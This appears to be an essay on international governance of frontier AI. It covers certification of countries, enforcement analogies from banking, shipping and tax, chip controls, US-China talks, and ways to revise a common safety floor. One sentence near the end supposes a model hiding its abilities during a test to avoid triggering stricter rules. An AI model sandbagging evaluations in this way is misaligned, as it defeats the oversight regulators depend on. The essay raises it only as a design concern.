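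Pupils can easily get around a city's ban on chatbots in schools by using one at home, but this only makes the ban less effective for that city's own pupils. If a rule on model weights were as easy to evade, that would be a strong reason for common action. Evasion matters to other places only if the harm moves with the firms or people who evade the rule.

A little of the effect crosses borders, for instance when a badly taught pupil later moves to another city. But if the leak share, the fraction of the benefit that reaches others, were 2%, a single rule in the two-country illustration would do better than separate ones only if the cost of strictness differed by less than 4%. Schools probably differ by more than that in class sizes, teachers' training and pupils' access to help at home.

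School districts also have different aims. Some may want children to practise writing without help, while others may care more about preparing them for jobs that use AI. Teachers and parents can judge these aims better than an international body can. A district can also change its policy the next term, although a pupil who has learned little for a year won't easily catch up.

Different bans also help people find out what works. Researchers could compare high school students in Los Angeles, where the moratorium applies to them, with those in New York, where the ban doesn't cover them. The cities differ in many other ways, so researchers would have to compare how results changed in each after September 2026, not just the scores themselves. They couldn't make this comparison if every district had the same ban.

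But not every AI rule about children is local. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual images of children. Whether a model can generate them depends on its training data and safety tuning. If it can, people can generate them wherever the model is available, so a country that allowed such a model would endanger children elsewhere. Generating these images therefore calls for a common prohibition, though using AI in lessons does not.

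### Objections to uniform duties

A common minimum could commit many countries to the same bad test, and developers could then train their models to pass it. CSIS describes something similar happening without a treaty. After California passed its frontier AI law, legislators in New York and Massachusetts moved towards the same narrower duties, which CSIS suggests may reflect a "lock-in effect".

This is a serious objection to putting one test in a treaty, but less so if the treaty fixes the danger level and leaves the tests to an annex that experts can update. National institutes could also write their own secret versions of a common test, so a developer couldn't prepare for all of them. If one institute's version gave a very different result, the other institutes would have a reason to check theirs. Countries could still agree on the wrong danger level.

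Expensive safety rules could protect large companies from smaller competitors. In an invented example, a test that costs $50 million a year would take 0.5% of the revenue of a developer that earns $10 billion and half the revenue of one that earns $100 million. The larger developer could afford the test and might even welcome it. Critics accused Anthropic of wanting to ban open-weight models to protect its business, but its CEO, Dario Amodei, denied this. CSIS also notes that mostly the same few companies give their views on all the main frameworks.

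Exempting small companies would solve the cost problem, but one of them could still publish a dangerous model. A better rule would apply the duty to any model near the danger level and have governments pay for small developers' tests. Most small developers would have no new duty because their models would be well below that level. Governments should also be suspicious of any rule that burdens open-weight developers but not large companies whose closed models pose the same danger.

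Limiting the publication of model weights would make research less open and take away some of the benefits of open weights, such as the ability to adapt a model to a language that large companies neglect. The loss would grow if every leading model eventually passed the danger level.

The limit should therefore apply to specific dangerous abilities rather than general intelligence. Developers could still publish a capable model if they filtered its training data more thoroughly than Moonshot did for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Bengio and colleagues report that such filtering can be ten times more effective at resisting later tampering than defences added after training. Approved researchers could study the full model on a secure server, though this would be less convenient than a download and some independent researchers might not get access. These drawbacks are acceptable where a single release could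 help someone kill thousands of people.

**Rich countries' priorities.** The people who write AI rules come mostly from a few places. CSIS found voices from the Global South "conspicuously absent" from the process that produced the frameworks it compared. Schwab and colleagues report that eleven countries outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its 2024 AI treaty. Five were in Latin America, the other six were high-income countries, and none was in Africa. Cameroon and Ghana joined the committee as observers only in 2025, after the text was final.

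Countries also have different needs. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) describes differences in development, capacity and priorities as obstacles to cooperation. For many governments, access to computing power and AI in local languages is more urgent than preventing a catastrophe. Requiring every country to build an expensive testing institute could take money from those needs.

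A narrow common minimum would avoid most of this burden, because the duties on testing and publication would fall mainly on countries with frontier developers. Concern about these companies extends beyond rich countries. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers that Schwab and colleagues found. But poorer countries would still lose useful models if others set the danger level at which models are restricted too low, and face more attacks if others set it too high. They should have a vote on that level, and their hospitals and banks should be among the first to get the defensive tools that a restricted model makes possible.

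## Enforcing a uniform floor without a world court

A vote on the danger level would do little for poorer countries if the countries with frontier developers could ignore the result. No court could stop them. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both governments accept its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China accepts it in general. Governments face the same problem with international rules on banking, shipping and tax, which they enforce mainly by deciding who may do business with them.

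### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries. They call this jurisdictional certification, and it would work in five steps:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards for developing and releasing frontier models.
2. Each country puts the standards into its own law and supervises its own developers.
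3. The organisation audits each country's laws and its ability to enforce them, and certifies the countries that pass.
4. Certified countries refuse AI products from uncertified ones, and can also refuse to sell them chips and models.
5. In a stronger version, a country has to apply these trade restrictions to keep its own certificate.

One reason to certify countries is that frontier developers guard their methods. An international team inspecting OpenAI or DeepSeek might carry secrets to a rival state. Under this proposal, American officials would inspect OpenAI, Chinese officials would inspect DeepSeek, and the organisation would check that both countries' officials did their job. But the organisation would depend on national regulators who may want to protect their own industry.

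The fifth step addresses a common weakness of sanctions. Punishing another country is costly, so each government waits for others to do it. If certification requires the trade restrictions, punishment happens by default, and governments would have to act together to prevent it.

But Trager and colleagues warn that this stronger version could unravel if a few key markets left. Suppose a country's AI companies earn $10 billion a year abroad, half of it in the United States, and meeting the standards would cost them $6 billion (these figures are invented). If every market takes part, losing the certificate costs them more than complying. If the United States leaves, they would lose only $5 billion without the certificate, so the country does better by leaving too. The next country then has less to lose by leaving.

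The proposed import ban would cover any goods whose supply chain involves AI from an uncertified country. This looks unworkable, because engineers now use AI in much of their work and customs officers cannot tell which model helped design a car's brakes. A ban on selling or hosting uncertified models would be much easier to enforce.

The proposal also leaves out AI that a state builds for its armed forces or intelligence services. Trager and colleagues expect arms control to be slower and harder, so they start with civilian AI. This is sensible, but a government could avoid the rules by moving a dangerous project into its defence ministry.

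Governments would also have to agree on who runs the organisation. The International Atomic Energy Agency guarantees board seats to the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology. An AI body could similarly reserve some seats for countries with frontier developers, which might otherwise refuse to join, and others for countries that have none but share the risk.

### Four systems that work without a world court

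| System | Sanction | What gives the sanction force | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel bank standards | Poor published grades | Banks' need for investors' trust and access to financial centres | Large members can live with a poor grade |
| Financial Action Task Force lists | Banks everywhere check the country's customers more closely | Access to international banking | Laws that nobody enforces |
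| Port inspection | Detention, or a ban from ports | Access to busy ports | Ships that use only lax ports |
| Global minimum tax | Other countries collect the missing tax | Multinationals' presence in many countries | An exemption for American companies |

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets the minimum capital that banks should hold against losses, but its standards have no legal force. In 1987, the United States and Britain agreed on a joint standard and suggested they would apply it to foreign banks in New York and London. Japan, whose banks held less capital, then joined the negotiations. The threat did much to bring about the committee's first agreement in 1988.

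Since 2012, supervisors from other member countries have compared each member's rules with the standards and published grades. All the members have adopted most of the rules, but a poor grade doesn't always change a large member's behaviour. In 2014 the assessors called the European Union "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades, and the EU kept several of the exceptions they had criticised. Members agreed on the latest standards in December 2017, but American regulators did not propose their version until 2023, and began reworking it after banks objected.

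The G7 countries founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its assessors examine each country's laws and measure how well they work in practice against eleven outcomes. FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list", and the worst on a "black list". Banks elsewhere then check payments from those countries more closely. Researchers at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP.

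Governments therefore work hard to get off the list. Pakistan, listed in 2018, completed 34 required actions before its removal in 2022. But many countries improve their laws more than their enforcement. A 2022 FATF review found that 52% of countries had the laws they needed to identify the real owners of companies, but only 9% were identifying them effectively. The lists also hurt people who have done nothing wrong, because some banks find it cheaper to drop customers in a listed country than to check them.

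**Port inspection.** The country where a ship is registered is mainly responsible for its safety, and many owners choose a country that checks little. In 1982, four years after the tanker *Amoco Cadiz* broke up off Brittany, fourteen European maritime authorities agreed to inspect foreign ships in their ports. Inspectors detain dangerous ships until the owners repair them, and ban repeat offenders. They inspect ships from countries with poor records more often, which gives owners a reason to register in a country with a better record.

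Detentions fell from more than 9% of inspections in 2000 to about 4% in recent years. Part of the fall may be due to changes in which ships inspectors choose to inspect. The system has little effect on ships that never visit a strict port, such as many of the ageing tankers that carry Russian and Iranian oil.

More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 to a global minimum tax, under which multinationals with revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15% tax in each country where they operate. If a company pays 5% on $100 million of profit in one country, its home country can collect the missing $10 million. If the home country doesn't, other countries where the company operates can. The low-tax country therefore gains little from its low rate and has a reason to collect the money itself. Bermuda, long a tax haven, introduced a 15% tax on large multinationals in 2025.

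The agreement was weakest against the most powerful country, the United States. In January 2025 President Trump declared that it had no force there, and Congress then considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied it to American companies. In June the other G7 governments agreed to exempt American groups from the rules that let foreign governments collect the difference, and the wider group accepted this in January 2026. American companies still have to pay the top-up taxes that countries charge on profits made on their own territory.

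A rule like the minimum tax could work for AI tests. If a developer's home country didn't test a model properly, any country where the developer wanted to sell it could run the missing tests and send the developer the bill. A lax home country would then save its developers no money on models they sell abroad, but it could still let them publish weights or run dangerous models in-house.

Port inspection and FATF's lists depend most on control of something scarce. A shipowner needs ports, and a bank in a small country needs partners in New York or London. The minimum tax depends on where multinationals do business, and Basel's grades depend mostly on reputation. A 2022 study cited by Trager and colleagues found that treaties with enforcement tied to trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims.

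### Whether chips could provide the leverage

Restricting sales of advanced AI chips is a natural way to enforce a common minimum, because very few companies can make them. TSMC manufactures most of the leading ones in Taiwan, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. A handful of governments could therefore agree to allow chip sales only to countries with adequate safety rules. The American rule on rented chips shows that such a condition can also cover data centres abroad.

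Chip controls work much better on large training runs than on models that already exist, because a group that wants to misuse a published model can rent enough chips to run it almost anywhere. To control training, Trager and colleagues suggest licensing data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips and forbidding them to serve unlicensed developers. But smugglers have already moved large numbers of restricted chips into China, and Chinese companies such as Huawei are making their own.

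The United States also already restricts chip sales to China for strategic reasons, regardless of China's safety rules. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary but not sufficient for receiving advanced chips. If China couldn't buy them even with excellent safety rules, withholding them would give it no reason to improve its rules. Chips are therefore better leverage over countries that could expect to receive them, such as Brazil or India, than over China, whose open-weight models matter most.

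China can retaliate, too, as it did in 2025 when it imposed export controls on rare earths in response to American tariffs (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). A floor that includes both countries will probably have to rely more on shared interest than on punishment.

### What exists for AI

The only binding international treaty devoted to AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in September 2024 but isn't in force yet. In October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, overheid.nl) listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan but not China. Only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May.

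The convention takes effect only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU counts toward the five but is not a member state, so four more signatories must ratify, at least three of them member states. Three months must pass after the fifth ratification, and the treaty enters into force on the first day of the following month. If the other four had all ratified on 10 December 2026, it would have entered into force on 1 April 2027.

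Each party can either apply the convention's principles and obligations directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures" that fit the treaty's purpose. The first three declarations on the subject differ. Norway will apply the obligations to private companies, Ukraine has chosen other measures, and the EU will rely on its AI Act.

This flexibility probably helped to attract signatures, but it would be a serious flaw in a floor for frontier models, because private companies build nearly all of them. The convention also largely exempts research and development, and lets parties exclude national security. It sets no danger level and requires no particular test. Its parties will report to one another on what they have done, without the backing of a court or trade sanctions. It is useful mainly as a forum where a more specific agreement could start.

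The network of AI safety institutes, by contrast, has the technical skill that a common floor would need, but it can't require anyone to do anything, and China doesn't belong to it. Its ten founding members, which include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the EU, first met in November 2024 and have since tested models together, partly to learn how much small differences in method change the results. In December 2025 they renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

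The United Nations includes nearly every country, and in August 2025 its General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel is to summarise evidence without prescribing policy, and both bodies cover only non-military AI. The United States voted against the panel's membership in February 2026. The panel could still help countries agree on how dangerous models are, as the IPCC did for climate change, but enforcement will have to come from elsewhere.

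### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most for frontier models, have begun to talk again. After presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors" (Brookings, 2026). This is close to the strongest candidate for a common floor, which is preventing the release of models that help private groups carry out mass-casualty attacks.

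In September the two presidents met again, in Washington. Their governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely. On 11 November Bessent said the dialogue had started, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

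These are commitments to talk, and neither country has promised to test a model or hold one back. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the talks as vulnerable to disputes over intent, access and verification, because the two countries are still competing over chips, talent and military uses. An incident channel could still be a practical start. If an American laboratory lost control of a model that then attacked Chinese hospitals, a quick explanation might keep Beijing from treating the attack as deliberate.

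Legal scholars Craig Martin and Michael Kelly are more optimistic about a real agreement. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), they argue that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for each country. Whether that is enough depends on how much a country could gain by cheating.

Suppose each country values the outcome at 10 if both hold back, 8 if it races ahead while the other holds back, 4 if both race, and 0 if it alone holds back (the numbers are invented). If a country thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*). Holding back is better if *p* is above two-thirds, so in this case the countries need good verification but no punishment.

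If racing ahead alone were worth 12, each country would do better by racing, even if it were certain the other would hold back. An agreement would then need a penalty for cheating worth more than 2. Governments are likely to see the situation this way if they believe the first to build a much more capable AI will gain a lasting military advantage. Evidence that nobody could control such an AI would reduce the value they place on building it first.

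In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that they and independent auditors can verify. Their claim is most plausible for large data centres, which are hard to hide, and least plausible for small changes to a finished model, which a few engineers can make on a modest number of chips.

### Judging whether another country's rules are good enough

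Countries with different laws can still meet the same floor. One country may decide by itself that another's rules are equivalent to its own. Under mutual recognition, two countries agree to accept each other's approvals or test results, so a developer needs to obtain them only once.

World trade law offers a sensible standard for judging whether different national rules are equivalent. In the 1990s the United States banned shrimp from countries that didn't require nets to let sea turtles escape. In 1998 the appeal body of the World Trade Organization ruled against the way the United States applied the ban, partly because it demanded essentially the same programme everywhere, regardless of local conditions. The United States then agreed to accept programmes "comparable in effectiveness", and won when Malaysia challenged the ban again in 2001. An AI treaty could likewise let countries choose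 between licences and audits, and compare the systems by how many dangerous models each one stops.

Measuring how well a country enforces the common minimum would require testing its regulator as well as reading its statutes. Suppose a neutral institute gives two regulators the same 20 models, having secretly trained ten of them to have a dangerous ability. One regulator catches nine of the ten and the other catches four. Other countries should accept the first regulator's approvals and refuse the second's, even if the second country's law is stricter on paper. A test with ten dangerous models can expose a bad regulator, though it is too small to distinguish a good one from a very good one.

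Some proposals aim to make the paperwork comparable. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) want countries to deliberately make their rules overlap, partly so that companies can't shop around for the laxest ones. They propose certification to unify the rules. The 2026 paper *Position* proposes a standard, computer-readable file that would travel with each AI system and describe its risks. The file could spread without a treaty, as inventories of software components did once the US government required them from its suppliers.

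These proposals would make approvals easier to compare, but a form can be filled in properly even if the model was badly tested. *Position* similarly points out that ISO 27001, a widely used security standard, covers how a company manages information rather than how its products behave. Countries should therefore start by recognizing each other's raw test results, which they can check by repeating the tests, and recognize final approvals only after the regulators have built up a track record.

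Aviation shows the risk of countries relying too readily on one another's approvals. Regulators around the world had largely accepted the American approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, and the American regulator had left much of the checking to Boeing. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash and Europe the day after that, both before the United States did, and European officials later reviewed the redesigned aircraft themselves. An AI agreement should similarly let any country suspend its recognition at once and explain afterwards.

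Politics can also distort these decisions. The EU allows personal data to flow freely to countries with "essentially equivalent" protection. The European Commission twice decided that arrangements with the United States met that standard, and the EU's Court of Justice overturned both decisions, in 2015 and 2020. The Commission had strong commercial reasons to approve the arrangements. A government that depends on American AI models would have similar reasons, so an independent body should make the assessment.

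### Raising the floor over time

A floor that suits the models of 2026 will soon be too low for some dangers and perhaps too high for others. Governments can revise it on a fixed schedule, when a trigger occurs, or after a review.

A schedule suits safeguards that take years to build. In 2008 governments agreed to cut the permitted sulphur in ships' fuel from 4.5% to 3.5% in 2012 and to 0.5% in 2020, which gave refineries and shipowners time to prepare. Countries could raise the required security of model weights in the same way. But a schedule can't account for surprises. Nobody in 2020 could have written a good timetable for the hacking ability of AI models.

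Rules that tighten when a measure crosses a set threshold can work faster. Under the Basel standards, supervisors can make banks hold extra capital when lending grows too fast. The guideline is to start adding capital when the ratio of credit to GDP is 2 percentage points above its trend, and to reach the maximum at 10 points. When one country raises the requirement, other members must apply it to their own banks' lending there, so foreign banks can't undercut local ones. An AI agreement could copy both the threshold and the shared obligation. If an open-weight model passed an agreed test of hacking skill, every member would have to apply stricter release rules to all developers.

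A model that hides its abilities during a test might not set off the trigger, so the agreement should include other triggers, such as a confirmed attack or a sudden rise in closed models' scores.

Reviews are slower but can take account of evidence that nobody foresaw. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to halve their use of CFCs, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, by the end of the century. After scientific reviews, governments agreed in 1990 to phase them out by 2000, and in 1992 brought the date for rich countries forward to 1996. If members can't reach consensus, they can speed up cuts in chemicals the treaty already covers by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the rich countries voting and a majority of the developing countries voting. The change then binds every member without further ratification.

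Ratifying each change to an AI agreement could take years, so AI governance needs a rule like the one in the international aviation convention. Under that convention, a new standard can take effect three months after governments receive it, unless a majority object. Countries can opt out of an aviation standard by giving notice, but an AI agreement couldn't allow this for the danger level.

Combining these methods would probably work best. A trigger would tighten the floor at once, but the change would lapse after a year unless a review confirmed it. Countries could loosen the permanent floor only by a vote after a review. They could then respond quickly to a new danger and eventually drop useless tests, but would find it hard to abandon a safeguard in a panic about a rival.

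### Countries outside the agreement

Port inspectors hold foreign ships to the standards in international shipping conventions, even ships from countries that never signed them. Members of an AI agreement could similarly require every model sold or hosted on their territory to pass the common tests, wherever its developer is based. Developers in non-member countries would then gain no advantage in members' markets from being outside the agreement.

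This would also put some pressure on open-weight developers, since many of them earn money when foreign businesses pay to use their models. If members' cloud companies couldn't host an untested model, publishing it would be less profitable. But criminals could still download the weights, so the agreement would need to include every country whose developers could publish a dangerous model.

Trade restrictions on a non-member should also end as soon as that country qualifies. If members kept changing the standard to protect their own companies, outsiders would have little reason to join and good grounds for a complaint under trade law.

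### Compliance on paper only

A country could pass the required law, appoint a regulator and then approve everything. AI governance already tends in this direction. Qiao and colleagues found that most of the 24 countries they assessed were relatively well prepared institutionally but weaker in safety evaluation, verification and compliance. An assessor who counted laws and agencies would overrate many of these countries.

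FATF's experience suggests grading a country's results separately from its laws. For AI, assessors could ask how many models a regulator had tested, how often it had demanded changes and how quickly it had received reports of known incidents. They could also retest a random sample of approved models. A regulator that had never refused a model might not be lax, because developers may fix problems before they apply, but it should have to show the records.

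Sanctions for weak enforcement should grow in stages. A country might first have to accept outside testers, then lose other countries' recognition of its approvals, and only then face limits on trade in chips or AI services. If total exclusion were the only penalty, other governments would hesitate to use it against a large country over a moderate failure, as Basel members would hesitate to shut out European banks.

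### Countries without the capacity to regulate

A country without frontier developers would have few duties. Rwanda, for instance, would mainly have to report incidents, stop local data centres from secretly hosting dangerous training runs and decide whose test results to accept.

Some countries will have large data centres before they have the staff to supervise them. Trager and colleagues suggest that the international organisation could monitor companies directly in any country that asked it to. The country would still impose any penalties, but it would save the cost of building its own technical agency and keeping it up to date. Other countries might also trust the results more, since the inspectors would have no local industry to protect.

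This kind of help has precedents. After a 2016 audit found a significant safety problem in Kyrgyzstan's oversight of aviation, the UN's civil aviation agency sent experts, and specialists from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained local staff. Under the Montreal Protocol, developing countries got ten extra years to phase out most CFCs, and richer countries paid into a fund to help them.

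Money to train staff would suit AI better than a ten-year delay in compliance. An old refrigerator does little extra damage while its owner waits for a new one, but a developer could use an unsupervised data centre to train a dangerous model within months. Until a country can inspect such a data centre itself, it should have to let someone else do so as a condition of receiving the chips for it.
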